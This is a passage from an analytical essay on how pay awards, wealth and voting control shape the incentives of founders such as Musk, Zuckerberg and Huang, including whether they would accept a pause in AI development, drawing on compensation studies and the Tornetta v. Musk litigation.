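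Korkeamäki, Liljeblom and Pasternack (2018), in *CEO's total wealth characteristics and implications on firm risk*, found that wealthier chief executives tended to run riskier companies, and that executives at riskier companies tended to have more of their wealth outside the company. These associations can't show whether risky companies attract such people or such people make their companies riskier.

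They also found that the connection between an executive's wealth and the company's risk was weaker where corporate governance was stronger. If oversight limits how much an executive's finances and tastes affect the company, then the incentives of a founder who controls his board, whatever they are, should influence the company more than a hired manager's would.

### What happens when the calendar raises an option grant

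The clearest evidence that awards change behaviour comes from ordinary American chief executives. *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) studied option grants at S&P 1500 companies from 1992 to 2010.

Options can encourage risk because their holder shares in gains but not in losses. Suppose an executive has an option to buy shares at $50. If the price stays at $50, the option earns him nothing. If he takes a gamble that makes the price equally likely to end at $30 or $70, he earns either nothing or $20 per share, an average of $10. But options also make his wealth rise and fall more sharply with the share price, which could lead a cautious executive to take fewer risks. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

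Simply comparing executives with many options to those with few wouldn't settle it either, because boards may grant more options when the company has promising but risky projects. Shue and Townsend got around this by using plans that fix an executive's grants for several years at a time, in two ways:

- Some plans fix the dollar value of the options each year, and the value usually jumps when a new plan begins. If an executive's earlier plans began in 1990 and 1992, the researchers predicted a jump in 1994, whether or not the board actually began a new plan that year. They then checked whether risk rose in the predicted years.
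- Other plans fix the number of options. If the share price rises from $50 to $60, an executive who gets 100,000 options a year receives a grant worth 20% more, while one on a fixed-value plan receives only about 83,000 options, worth the same as before. The researchers compared how the two groups responded when share prices rose across their industry, which no single executive controls.

The two methods rest on different assumptions and gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. For a share with an annual volatility of 40%, that is a rise to between 41.1% and 41.7%. The effect is modest, but these results are much better evidence of cause and effect than the Swedish studies.

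Most of the extra volatility came from borrowing, which magnifies shareholders' gains and losses relative to what they have invested. The effect on investment was small and generally not statistically significant. This matters for a pause because deciding whether to train or release a model is much more like an investment decision than a decision to borrow, which can leave what the company makes unchanged. The effect seemed larger in finance and high technology, where executives may have more ways to take risks, but Shue and Townsend call that evidence only suggestive.

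They also found a larger effect where the new grant was big compared with the options the executive already held. By that standard, Huang's regular grants should have very little influence on him. But Musk's 2025 Tesla award isn't small even compared with his existing stake, since its 423.7 million shares equal about 59% of the shares and options he already had.

The Tesla award also resembles an option, because it pays nothing until the company is worth $2 trillion. Suppose Musk could choose between a steady course that took Tesla to $1.9 trillion and a gamble with equal chances of $1.2 trillion and $2.6 trillion. Both average $1.9 trillion, but only the gamble could earn him the first two tranches, provided he also met the operational milestones. His existing shares would lose as much in the bad outcome as they would gain in the good one, so they give him no similar reason to gamble.

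The study supports the view that awards can change how much financial risk an executive takes, but it doesn't measure whether they make him more careless about safety. Share-price volatility is different from danger to the public, because a company could release an unsafe model without its share price moving much, and an unexpected pause could send the price down sharply.

### Founders who accept less pay

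Founders often work for less than a hired manager would. *Stewards, Agents, and the Founder Discount* (Wasserman, 2006) found that founders at private companies received less cash pay than other executives.

Founders may accept less pay because they enjoy running a company they created. They may also have less bargaining power, since a board knows that a founder is unlikely to leave for slightly better pay elsewhere. Wasserman's founders were also running young private companies, where saving cash can help the business survive. Whatever the reason, a founder's willingness to take the job for less money concerns the participation condition, and is little evidence of how he would respond to a decision that changed the value of his shares.

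There is some evidence that wealth affects how hard founders work. A 2005 study by Bitler, Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen, as summarised by Elsilä and colleagues, found that entrepreneurs with more wealth outside their business worked fewer hours, and that both effort and ownership were related to how well the business did. This fits the theory that people take more leisure as they get richer. But most of Zuckerberg's and Huang's wealth is probably inside their businesses, and working fewer hours is a very different choice from stopping a project.

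*The Ruse of a One-Dollar CEO Salary* (Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, 2011) found that American executives who took $1 salaries were often already wealthy, and that they tended to make up for the lost salary with stock awards, which attract less public attention. A $1 salary therefore doesn't by itself show that money has stopped mattering to an executive. Musk fits this pattern fairly well, since he refused a salary but sought enormous stock awards. Zuckerberg doesn't, because he receives no new stock.

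Executives sometimes ask for less pay for the sake of appearances. Among the 41 directors in the British survey who had made a significant cut to a chief executive's pay and gave reasons, about four in ten said the executive had requested it. One told Edmans and colleagues that chief executives should be tough on their own pay to show sensitivity to the circumstances. A low salary may improve a founder's reputation at almost no cost, so Zuckerberg's $1 salary is weak evidence about how he would react to losing $25 billion.

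### Billionaires who move to avoid tax

Very rich people respond to money when responding is easy. Moretti and Wilson (2023), in *Taxing Billionaires*, studied where the 400 richest Americans on the Forbes list lived before and after a change in estate taxes, which are charged on what people leave when they die. Until 2001, a federal credit offset the differences between states' estate taxes, so a billionaire's total bill was the same wherever he lived. Congress then phased out the credit, which gave billionaires in states with an estate tax a strong financial reason to leave.

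The number of people on the list in those states then fell relative to the states without the tax. Older billionaires responded more strongly, as one would expect if they were thinking about an approaching tax bill. This is good evidence that billionaires are not indifferent to money, although some may have been protecting their heirs or objecting to the tax on principle.

But moving is a small burden for a billionaire compared with the tax it can save. Suppose a founder with $200 billion lives in a state that would take 16% of his estate. Ignoring any federal deduction, moving to a state with no estate tax would save his heirs $32 billion. If new houses, lawyers and inconvenience were as bad for him as losing $100 million, he would move even if he valued each dollar his heirs received at only a third of a cent. His move would therefore show only that he cares about money at least a little.

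He also gives up almost nothing else by moving, because he keeps his shares, votes and job, and advisers can do most of the work. But changing the company's strategy may require him to abandon a project he believes in, disappoint employees, or let a competitor get ahead. A payment large enough to make a founder move could therefore be far too small to change his mind about AI.

More recent work suggests that money still matters in negotiations with ordinary chief executives. *How Executive Compensation Changes In Response to Personal Income Tax Shocks* (Bennett, Coles and Wang, 2020, revised April 2026) found that American chief executives' pay rose by an extra 6.4% to 7.4% after large increases in state income tax. The extra pay covered a substantial part of the added tax, and it was larger for executives with more job options.

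The likely reason is that boards didn't want them to leave. Founders are unlikely to resign over a few percentage points of income tax, and those with tiny salaries have little taxable pay for a board to top up. The result is therefore better evidence of what it takes to keep a hired manager than of what would change a founder's decisions.

### Applying these results to founders worth over $100 billion

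No study has a usable sample of people worth more than $100 billion. There are too few of them, and they differ in too many ways, for researchers to separate the effect of pay from the effects of personality, control or the type of company they run. Even the billionaires Moretti and Wilson studied were mostly far poorer than Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang are now.

More data on ordinary rich executives wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Most of these studies compare people with different amounts of money, whereas the question is what happens to one person's motives as he becomes vastly richer. Founders who reach $100 billion are also unusual, because many people would have sold their shares or retired long before then. Those who stay may care more than most about the work, winning, or money as a measure of success.

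Applying findings about hired managers to rich founders could overstate the effect of pay. An award that encourages someone with $5 million to take more risk might be trivial to Huang. The threat of dismissal, which gives a board some influence over a hired manager, would also mean little to a founder who controls the shareholder vote.

But it could also make pay look like a weaker incentive than it is. Tesla can offer Musk far more than most of the executives in these samples could have earned. If a founder faces less oversight than a manager, even a small change in what he wants could have a large effect on the company.

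A board could also misread the evidence on founders' low salaries and conclude that a founder doesn't care about money, when he accepted a small salary partly because he owns so much stock. That board would be unprepared if he resisted a pause in AI work because it threatened the value of his shares.

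## Elon Musk's 2018 Tesla award: did it add any incentive?

The lawsuit over Musk's 2018 Tesla award comes closer than statistics on thousands of executives to showing what a particular founder would have done without an award, because the two sides had to argue that question with evidence. Richard Tornetta, a Tesla shareholder, sued to cancel the award. The five-day trial in Delaware's Court of Chancery in November 2022 drew on 1,704 exhibits, including private emails in which Musk explained what he wanted the money for. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick set out this evidence in detail and cancelled the whole award. Delaware's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025.

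Musk was much poorer in 2018 than he is now. His Tesla shares were worth about $13 billion when the board made the grant, so the case concerns a very rich founder, but not one who already had $100 billion.

### What Tesla offered him

In January 2018 Tesla's board granted Musk options in 12 tranches, each covering 1% of the company's shares. He could buy the shares at $350.02, their market price just before the grant, so he would profit only if the price rose. To earn each tranche he had to meet two targets:

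- Tesla's market value had to grow by another $50 billion. The targets ran from $100 billion for the first tranche to $650 billion for the last.
- Tesla had to reach one more operational target from a list of 16, eight for revenue and eight for adjusted EBITDA.

The 2018 award used the same averaging rule as the 2025 award, so a brief jump in the share price wouldn't count. Musk had ten years to earn the tranches, and he had to keep the shares for five years after buying them. He also had to remain either chief executive or both executive chairman and chief product officer.

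Tesla told its shareholders that the award could be worth at most $55.8 billion. Its estimated value on the day of the grant, allowing for the chance that Musk would miss the targets, was $2.6 billion. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, put the award at about 250 times the median pay of chief executives at comparable companies. Tesla had ten years to meet the targets, and it grew much faster than that schedule required. Musk had earned four of the 12 tranches by the end of 2020 and all of them by January 2023, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025).

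### Why the court thought his shares were enough

McCormick's main objection was that Musk already had a very strong reason to make Tesla grow. He owned 21.9% of the company, so each $50 billion rise in its market value made him about $11 billion richer without any award.

He also had no plans to leave. In May 2017 he told investors that he didn't expect to be chief executive forever but intended to stay involved with Tesla for the rest of his life. At the trial he testified that he would have stayed even if shareholders had rejected the award. That testimony is fairly convincing because it hurt his own side's case.

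Although the directors worried that Musk's other companies would distract him, the award didn't require him to spend any set amount of time at Tesla. Two directors planned to raise the subject with him in September 2017, but nobody did. Musk called the idea "silly", and Todd Maron, then Tesla's general counsel, testified that asking would have been like saying goodbye to him.

McCormick compared Musk with Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Bill Gates of Microsoft, who built enormous companies without taking equity awards. In her account, their boards recognised that the founders' existing shares were incentive enough. *The Bill Comes Due*, law professor Lipton's commentary on the ruling, gives another explanation: any pay deal between a controlling shareholder and the board looks like self-dealing, so controlling shareholders often avoid pay altogether. The comparison therefore shows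 that founders can do extraordinarily well without awards, but not that an award would have had no effect on them. Bezos is the most useful comparison for Musk, because he also owned a rocket company while he ran Amazon.

In August 2017 the Tesla board's pay consultant asked on a slide whether Musk needed more pay, given how much his shares could gain. McCormick found no evidence that any director considered the question. Several directors had close personal or business ties to Musk, and she concluded that he had effectively controlled the negotiations.

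Under Delaware law, that conclusion required Musk and the directors to prove that the award was fair. McCormick ruled that they had failed to prove Tesla needed it. She did not have to decide whether the award had changed Musk's behaviour, so her ruling is weaker evidence against pay incentives than it may seem.

### The case for paying an owner who can work elsewhere

Musk could have kept all his Tesla shares and profited from the company's growth while someone else ran it and he worked at SpaceX. The award gave him a reason to stay that his shares did not, because he would lose any unearned tranches if he gave up his senior role. The directors argued that without an added incentive he would have spent more time at SpaceX, where he could pursue space travel and perhaps also earn more.

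This is a good reply to McCormick, but it is hard to reconcile with another of the directors' claims, that Tesla desperately needed Musk. The more Tesla depended on him, the more value his shares would have lost if he had left. Semafor made a related point in August 2025, doubting that Musk would go far from Tesla because no other company could pay him as much as he had tied up there. But he didn't need another employer to match that sum, since he could keep his shares and give Tesla less attention.

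McCormick asked why the board hadn't limited Musk's outside work if it mattered so much. Lipton suggests that the board chose to pay for results and let Musk decide how much work those results required. That is a sensible way to pay someone whose hours are hard to monitor, though Musk would also be paid if Tesla grew because of other people's work or a rising stock market.

In *Explaining the Compensation of Superstar CEOs*, a preliminary draft, Bertomeu, Marinovic and Milone (2024) assumed that the award was the best one for shareholders and estimated what the board must have believed when it chose the terms. On that assumption, the board expected Musk's effort to add about $30 billion to Tesla's value, and expected putting Tesla first to cost him about $6.6 billion in other opportunities. They concluded that Tesla could not have secured the effort without options, except perhaps at a prohibitive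 cost. They also inferred that Musk's large stake weakened his bargaining position, because his own shares would lose value if he announced he was leaving.

Musk's 21.9% of that $30 billion is about $6.6 billion, so on these rounded figures his existing shares alone would have roughly covered the cost. The draft can't settle the dispute in any case, because Bertomeu and colleagues assumed that the board had chosen well, which McCormick doubted.

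Kevin Murphy, the directors' expert witness, had previously said that the pay of similar executives was "a critical benchmark" for a board to consider. McCormick cited this against the directors, who had never commissioned a proper comparison. The pay consultant testified that one would have been useless because the award was so far outside the normal range. He had a point about incentives, since other companies' pay is little help in predicting how a man with $13 billion of Tesla shares and a rocket company will divide his time. But a comparison would have shown the directors how much more they were offering than anyone else.

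### Whether the targets motivated him in themselves

The directors also argued that Musk responds to ambitious goals. One director, Antonio Gracias, testified that the board wanted milestones that would give him "dopamine hits". McCormick accepted that such goals motivate Musk, and Lipton thought the board might have got his best work by turning his pay into a game.

If Musk found reaching the targets rewarding in itself, however, Tesla could have offered him much less. The defendants never explained why each tranche had to be 1% of the company. They might have argued that a small award would have insulted him, as the theory of fair pay by Chaigneau and colleagues would suggest. Gracias came close to this argument when he testified that chief executives need to feel they are treated fairly.

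Musk's reaction to the shareholder vote also suggests he cared about recognition. In March 2018 Maron told him the award would probably pass but that two large shareholders were voting against it. Musk asked Maron to tell one of them that he was "very offended", and said he wanted to persuade one to sell its shares in all his companies. He was already likely to get the award, so money alone doesn't explain his anger.

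It is also unclear how ambitious the targets were. *Musk's $56 billion*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by finance professors Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, defends the award's design. They examined American companies from 1950 to 2017, counting each company in each year as one case. Market value grew as fast as the full award required in only 6.4% of cases, and the company also met the revenue and profit requirements in only 1.2% of cases. They put the award's cost to Tesla at $2.3 billion, or $230 million a year for ten years, rather than the $56 billion in the headlines. But they did not compare the award's incentive with the one Musk's existing shares gave him.

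Tesla's internal forecasts made the operational targets look much easier. In December 2017 management projected that Tesla would meet seven of them by 2019 and eleven by 2020. Soon after the shareholder vote, Tesla disclosed that it considered three of them probable, meaning more than 70% likely. But Tesla often missed its forecasts, and Musk also needed to reach a market-value target to earn each tranche. In simulations by Tesla's valuation adviser, the company reached the first market-value target about 46% of the time and each target from the sixth onward less than 10% of the time. The targets therefore rose from fairly modest to very ambitious.

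### How much the award added to his stake

If Tesla's market value rose from $50 billion to $650 billion, Musk's existing shares would gain 21.9% of $600 billion, or about $131 billion. The award could add at most another $55.8 billion, or about 43% more.

This probably understates the award slightly. The $55.8 billion appears to allow for Tesla issuing more shares over the years, which would reduce the value of Musk's options, while the $131 billion does not. The options let him buy shares at the starting price, so each would gain as much as a share he already owned. He had options on 12% of the company and owned 21.9% of it, so if both are treated alike, the award added about 55% to what he stood to gain.

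The award also grew much more valuable as Tesla approached the top target. The figures below start from Tesla's $59 billion value at the option price and assume that the company issued no new shares and met enough operational targets.

| Tesla's market value | Options earned so far | Gain on the options | Gain on his existing shares | Addition from the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% of the company | $0.4 billion | $9 billion | 5% |
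| $200 billion | 3% | $4 billion | $31 billion | 14% |
| $350 billion | 6% | $17 billion | $64 billion | 27% |
| $500 billion | 9% | $40 billion | $97 billion | 41% |
| $650 billion | 12% | $71 billion | $129 billion | 55% |

These figures support McCormick's case for the early years. In 2018, the only targets with a reasonable chance of being met were those at which the award added little to what Musk would gain anyway. The figures support the directors' case more for the later years. If Tesla's market value rose from $600 billion to $650 billion, Musk would gain about $11 billion on his shares and slightly more on the award, so the award roughly doubled an already large incentive.

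If Musk was deciding whether to stay, the award could have mattered more than the 43% figure suggests. Suppose Tesla would have reached $350 billion under another chief executive and $650 billion under him. Staying would then earn him $66 billion on his existing shares, and the full award would add $55.8 billion, increasing his gain from staying by 85%. If Tesla would have stagnated without him, the increase would be 43%. If he was certain to stay anyway, as he testified, the award could only have affected how hard he worked there.

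The award would also have affected how he divided his time. Suppose an hour of his work would add $1,000 to the value of either Tesla or SpaceX. If he owned about half of SpaceX, as he does now, he would gain roughly $500 from an hour there and $219 from an hour at Tesla. Earning all 12 tranches would raise his gain at Tesla to about $340, still less than at SpaceX. Before he had earned them all, an hour that helped Tesla reach its next target could be worth more.

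The options also increase Musk's losses when Tesla's value falls. Once he had earned all of them, a decision that took $50 billion off Tesla's value would cost him about $17 billion instead of $11 billion. An award like this therefore gives a founder more reason to avoid a pause that would lower the share price.

All these comparisons count every dollar equally, but the award added less incentive if money matters less to Musk as he gets richer. Tesla reaching a market value of $650 billion would have multiplied the value of his Tesla holdings by 13 without the award and by 18 with it. If we ignore his other assets, the award would have increased his satisfaction from reaching the top target by about 13% under logarithmic utility and about 2% with a γ of 2.

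### Money for Mars

Musk may have had a use for the money in which each extra dollar loses value less quickly. McCormick found that Musk saw his Tesla pay as a way to fund colonising Mars, which he believes could save humanity from extinction, including extinction caused by AI. In mid-2017 he told Maron in an email that he wanted the extra pay "just so that I can put as much as possible towards minimizing existential risk". He probably didn't write this to influence a judge, since Tornetta sued about a year later. McCormick concluded that Musk sincerely held these beliefs.

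A colony on Mars could use far more money than one man could spend on himself. If Musk valued each extra dollar for what it could do there, he might want his fiftieth billion almost as much as his first. The award would then have added close to the full 43%. This is the best reason in the trial record to think that pay could still influence someone so rich.

But the $131 billion gain on his existing shares could also have paid for colonising Mars. Musk could also pursue that goal by working at SpaceX, which builds the rockets, and this made it harder for Tesla to keep his attention. McCormick objected that colonising Mars had nothing to do with what Tesla's shareholders wanted from the award.

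Musk also didn't try to get as much money as he could. He first proposed an award of 15% of Tesla's shares, or about 25 million. In November 2017 he asked for what he thought was a smaller award, but Maron's team calculated that it would come to almost 29 million shares. Musk replied that this was more than he intended and reduced it to 20.9 million. No director had asked him to, and he later described it as "me negotiating against myself". He may have wanted an award that shareholders would more readily accept, but McCormick could not determine his reason. Giving up more than a quarter of the November request suggests that raising money for Mars wasn't his only concern.

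### Why Tesla's growth doesn't prove that the award worked

The directors argued that the award was worthwhile because Tesla thrived after granting it. That follows only if the award made Musk work harder or better, and this in turn made Tesla grow. McCormick found that the directors had proved neither.

The timing of Musk's work gives little evidence of whether the award motivated him. He increased his hours at Tesla towards the end of 2017, before the board approved the award, when the company was struggling to produce its Model 3 car. He was already negotiating the award and may have had it in mind, but the production crisis was an obvious reason to work more. In the weeks before the trial in November 2022, he was spending most of his time at Twitter, which he had just bought. Tesla had met every market-value target by June 2022. The award may have held his attention only while he still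 had tranches to earn, or he may have turned to Twitter even if some had remained.

Tesla's earlier history doesn't provide a clean comparison either, because there was no comparable period when Musk led the company without an award. He received one in 2009, and the board gave him another, similar to the 2018 award, in 2012. Tesla's market value grew more than 15-fold in the five years after the 2012 award. Shue and Townsend could rely on preset grant schedules across many companies, but Musk proposed the size and structure of his own award, and Tesla is a single company.

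### What the appeal decided

Five Delaware Supreme Court justices restored the award without deciding whether it was fair (*In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, 2025). They had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties, but agreed that McCormick should not have cancelled the award (quoted in O'Connell, 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*).

A court can cancel an agreement this way only if it can put both sides back where they started. Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package* that the justices thought this impossible because Musk could not take back six years of work and Tesla's shareholders could not return the gains they had made in that time. Tornetta had not established a right to any other remedy, so the court awarded $1 in damages. Gibson Dunn points out that the justices did not decide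 whether Musk had controlled Tesla or whether a second shareholder vote in 2024 had validated the award.

They did reject the idea that Musk's existing shares, which he had acquired earlier, could count as payment for his work after 2018. This point concerns what Tesla owed him for work he had already done, and doesn't answer McCormick's argument about incentives. Tesla could owe him the options even if he would have worked just as hard without them.

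## Control: what founders keep or ask for when money is also on offer

Musk's 2018 options will give him votes as well as money. Exercising them will raise his share of Tesla's votes from a little under 13% to 20.3%, so he may have wanted the award for the money, the votes or both. Most of what founders bargain for combines the two. A founder shows which he values more only when he has to give up some of one to get more of the other, and that rarely happens.

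### Why a founder might want control

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) argues that a founder wants control because he believes his plan will earn more than the market return, a belief the paper calls his *idiosyncratic vision*, and investors can't yet judge whether he is right. The usual explanation is that a controlling shareholder can take more than his share, for example by getting the company to overpay him. Investors may be unable to judge the plan because explaining it fully might let competitors copy it, or because the founder has nothing to show them except his own conviction. When the business has a setback, they can't tell whether the plan is bad, the founder is lazy or he was unlucky. If they have control, they may close the company or replace him before the plan has had time to work.

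Henry Ford lost two companies because he didn't control them. Investors in the first wanted to sell cars immediately, and they shut it down when Ford kept delaying production to improve the design. At the second he again resisted starting production, so the investors replaced him, renamed the company Cadillac and successfully built the car he had designed. He insisted on keeping control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani use the story to show how much founders value control, but they note that it doesn't prove founders right, since Cadillac succeeded too. The story is also a useful comparison for AI, because Ford wanted to release a product later than his investors did.

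On this theory, a founder who demands control may still care a great deal about money. He expects his plan to make him and the other shareholders richer. Goshen and Hamdani treat pride, fame and political power as separate benefits, which only the founder enjoys. Their theory therefore predicts that a founder with control would pause AI work only if he thought the pause would pay off eventually, perhaps by preventing an accident that could ruin the company.

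A founder who owns most of the shares as well as most of the votes bears most of the losses from his own mistakes. Dual-class shares weaken that discipline. Zuckerberg bears about 14% of the losses from a bad decision at Meta, and other shareholders bear the rest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder-CEO may pursue a costly, fanciful vision that exposes the company to excessive risk.

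### What control costs the founders of young companies

Startup founders often have to choose between control and money. Investors and experienced managers can make a company more valuable, but they usually want shares, board seats or a say in decisions in return. Wasserman (2008), in *The founder's dilemma*, called this a choice between being "king" and being "rich".

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, used surveys of 6,130 private American startups between 2005 and 2012 to estimate how much less startups were worth when founders kept control. He looked at whether founders kept a majority of the board and whether they remained chief executive. Each form of control was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower, measured by the share price in the latest funding round multiplied by the number of shares before that round. If the two effects compound, a startup whose founder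 kept both was worth 31% to 39% less than one whose founder had given up both. The difference was largest among startups at least three years old.

This doesn't prove that control caused the lower valuations. A founder with a weak business may keep control because no investor wants to buy in. For startups that answered the survey more than once, Wasserman compared each company with itself over time. That removes fixed differences between companies, but it doesn't rule out changes in a company's prospects. Giving up control has drawbacks too. strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value* notes that venture capitalists may push a company to take bigger risks, and that replacing a charismatic founder can worry other investors.

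Lew Cirne, a founder in Wasserman's paper, faced the choice between money and control twice. He gave investors three of the five board seats at his software company, Wily Technology, and they replaced him as chief executive. His successor sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could never have created so much value himself, but he regretted the decisions that had lost him the job. At his next company, New Relic, he used his own money for as long as he could and kept control, even when that meant slower growth. We would expect this if control keeps its value to a founder while extra money loses value as he gets richer. It is only one case, though, and Zuckerberg and Musk have ended up with both money and control.

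### Musk's request for a quarter of Tesla's votes

In January 2024 Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of its votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build such products outside Tesla. He had already founded xAI, so investors had reason to take this seriously.

A quarter of the votes would not have given him control. If every shareholder voted, he would still lose when two-thirds of the other votes went against him. With the 13% he held at the time, that threshold was 57%. He said he wanted enough votes to be influential, but not so many that shareholders couldn't overrule him.

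Tesla has only one class of shares, so more votes would normally bring more money as well. The company was worth about $700 billion that month, and another 12% of it would have cost more than $80 billion. His request is therefore poor evidence that he ranks control above money. But he also said that a dual-class structure would be fine, though he had been told that Tesla couldn't adopt one after listing its shares. That is better evidence, since he appeared willing to take the votes without the extra shares. On the other hand, he had given up Tesla votes in 2022 by selling more than $20 billion of its stock, largely to buy control of Twitter.

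Musk returned to the subject on an earnings call in October 2025, two weeks before shareholders voted on his new award. According to Reuters, he asked whether, if he built "this enormous robot army", he could "just be ousted at some point in the future". The full award would raise his share of the votes to about 29%, but only if he met every target, including a market value of $8.5 trillion. His concern may well be sincere, as he had been raising it for almost two years. But he was also campaigning for the award, and it is easier to ask shareholders for protection against being ousted than for up to $1 trillion.

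### SpaceX gave him the votes first

Musk can already vote the shares in his SpaceX awards, but he receives their value only if he meets the targets. At the June 2026 listing he would hold about 82.4% of the votes, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026); Reuters puts the figure at 85%. As long as he holds most of the Class B votes, he can choose a majority of the directors even if every other shareholder objects.

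Musk didn't need the award shares to control SpaceX. The company expected to list at $135 a share and a value of about $1.75 trillion, which implies roughly 13 billion shares. His awards cover 1.3 billion Class B shares with ten votes each, so the company must have had at least 25 billion votes. Without the awards, he would still have had more than 60% of the remaining votes. The extra votes could help him keep control if SpaceX issues more shares or he sells some of his own.

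The SpaceX award is therefore hard to read as Musk giving up money for control. The board gave him the votes without asking him to give up anything, and he kept the chance to collect hundreds of billions of dollars later. His low salary doesn't prove he made that trade either. Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reports that SpaceX paid him $54,080 in 2025 and its president, Gwynne Shotwell, $85.8 million. His gains from the listing were far larger than either sum.

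Some large investors think Musk was simply taking what a friendly board would give him. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and two New York officials criticised about half a dozen of SpaceX's rules as serving Musk (Fortune, 2026). CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, also objected to the company's voting structure because it believes shareholders should have votes in proportion to what they own.

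Control can also make it easier for a founder to get paid. SpaceX is a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or an independent pay committee. *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) quotes David Larcker, a Stanford professor, who thought this status might spare SpaceX some of Tesla's legal trouble over pay. If so, even a founder who cared only about money would want voting control.

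But control doesn't always lead to higher pay. Meta has the same status, yet it has kept a mostly independent board and pays Zuckerberg $1.

### The talks on merging SpaceX and Tesla

A merger with SpaceX could give Musk the control of Tesla he has asked for, even if he met none of the targets in his award. Barclays analysts estimated that if SpaceX bought Tesla at the companies' current sizes, he would own about 37% of the combined company and have 56% of its votes. That is a smaller share of the votes than he has at SpaceX now, but nearly three times his share at Tesla.

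Musk told investors in October 2026 that the SpaceX and Tesla boards had formed special committees to discuss a merger, and that he thought a merger would be a good idea. *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* (Barbarino, 2026) reports that SpaceX said its committee would evaluate a combination, while Tesla said its committee would explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX. Two directors from SpaceX and three from Tesla lead the talks, and *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger* (Singh) names Denholm among them. Musk has stayed out of the talks because of his conflict of interest, but SpaceX says a deal would need his approval as controlling shareholder.

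Tesla and SpaceX had not agreed on a merger when Tesla held its annual meeting on 3 December. Denholm told shareholders that the committees were making progress but couldn't guarantee a deal, as *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reports. Mint's *Tesla-SpaceX merger* cites CNBC and Bloomberg reports that the companies hoped to finish before Christmas and might announce a deal that month. It valued SpaceX at $1.9 trillion and Tesla at $1.7 trillion. Holders of more than half of all Tesla's shares must approve the merger, so shares that aren't voted count against it.

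These talks could test Musk's priorities better than any of his earlier bargaining. An all-stock merger at current market prices would leave his wealth roughly unchanged and greatly increase his power over Tesla. It would also cancel his 2025 Tesla award, because the company is still worth less than the first target of $2 trillion. If SpaceX paid more for Tesla, he could earn the first tranche, but he owns a much larger fraction of SpaceX, so he would probably lose more from the overpayment than he gained. If he accepted a merger at market prices without a replacement award, he would be giving up a chance at hundreds of billions of dollars for control.

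He may not have to make that choice. Murphy, Tesla's former expert witness, told Reuters that the boards would probably keep the existing plans and adjust the targets for the larger company. Musk also has business reasons for a merger. He has said that the companies could benefit from working together on AI software, chip design and robotics, according to Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026). But Charles Elson, a governance expert at the University of Delaware, dismissed Musk's pay package as a motive, calling it "a distraction from the real story, which is complete control."

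### Zuckerberg and Yahoo's billion dollars

In 2006, Yahoo offered about $1 billion for Facebook, now Meta. Zuckerberg was 22 and owned roughly a quarter of the company, so he could have made about $250 million before tax. Peter Thiel, one of the company's three directors, later said that he and another director had leaned towards accepting. By his account, Zuckerberg said he would only use the money to start another social network, and he liked the one he already had.

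Zuckerberg's refusal of Yahoo's offer turned out to be very profitable. Microsoft bought a small stake in October 2007 at a price that valued Facebook at $15 billion, and Zuckerberg's shares are now worth about a thousand times what Yahoo would have paid him. He may have refused because he expected a better offer.

But that would have been a very risky bet for someone with little other money. Suppose he had logarithmic utility and expected Facebook either to reach $15 billion, making his quarter worth $3.75 billion, or to fail and leave him with $100,000. To refuse $250 million, he would have needed to think success was at least 74% likely, or 46% if failure would still have left him with $25 million. Few outsiders would have given Facebook those odds in 2006. Zuckerberg was therefore unusually confident, unusually willing to take risks or unwilling to give up the company, but we can't tell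 which from his refusal alone. Goshen and Hamdani would expect a founder to combine great confidence with a strong desire for control.

### His plan to give away shares and keep the votes

Zuckerberg's later plan more clearly separated wanting control from wanting money. In December 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. If he gave away enough of them, he would eventually have lost control of the company. The following April Facebook proposed issuing two new nonvoting Class C shares for each existing share. Zuckerberg could then have given away or sold his Class C shares, two-thirds of his stake, and kept all his votes.

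A calculation with his present holding shows how much difference this would make. If one person owns all the ten-vote shares, he needs a fraction *x* of the company to have half the votes, where

10x = 1 − x, so x = 1/11, or about 9.1%

Zuckerberg owns about 14% of Meta. Today he could part with roughly $88 billion of his shares and still control the company. With the Class C shares, each voting share would represent a third as much of the company, so he could keep control with about 3% and part with nearly $200 billion.

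Shareholders sued, arguing that the plan would extend Zuckerberg's control and give them nothing in return. The company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy and still keep control for at least 20 years.

I think this is the best evidence that any of the three founders values control separately from money. Zuckerberg was prepared to part with most of his fortune, but he wanted to keep the votes. The evidence is limited because the money was to go to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which he and his wife control, so he would still have decided how to spend it. In the end, he didn't have to choose between funding his philanthropy and keeping his votes.

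A plan like this could also change how much a pause would cost a founder. If Zuckerberg had given away two-thirds of his stake, a 10% fall in Meta's share price would cost him about $8 billion instead of $25 billion. But if the rest of his wealth were still all in Meta, he would still lose 10% of it. Measured as a percentage of his wealth, his incentive to protect the share price would weaken if he sold shares and invested the proceeds elsewhere, but not if he gave them away.

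### How Huang leads without special votes

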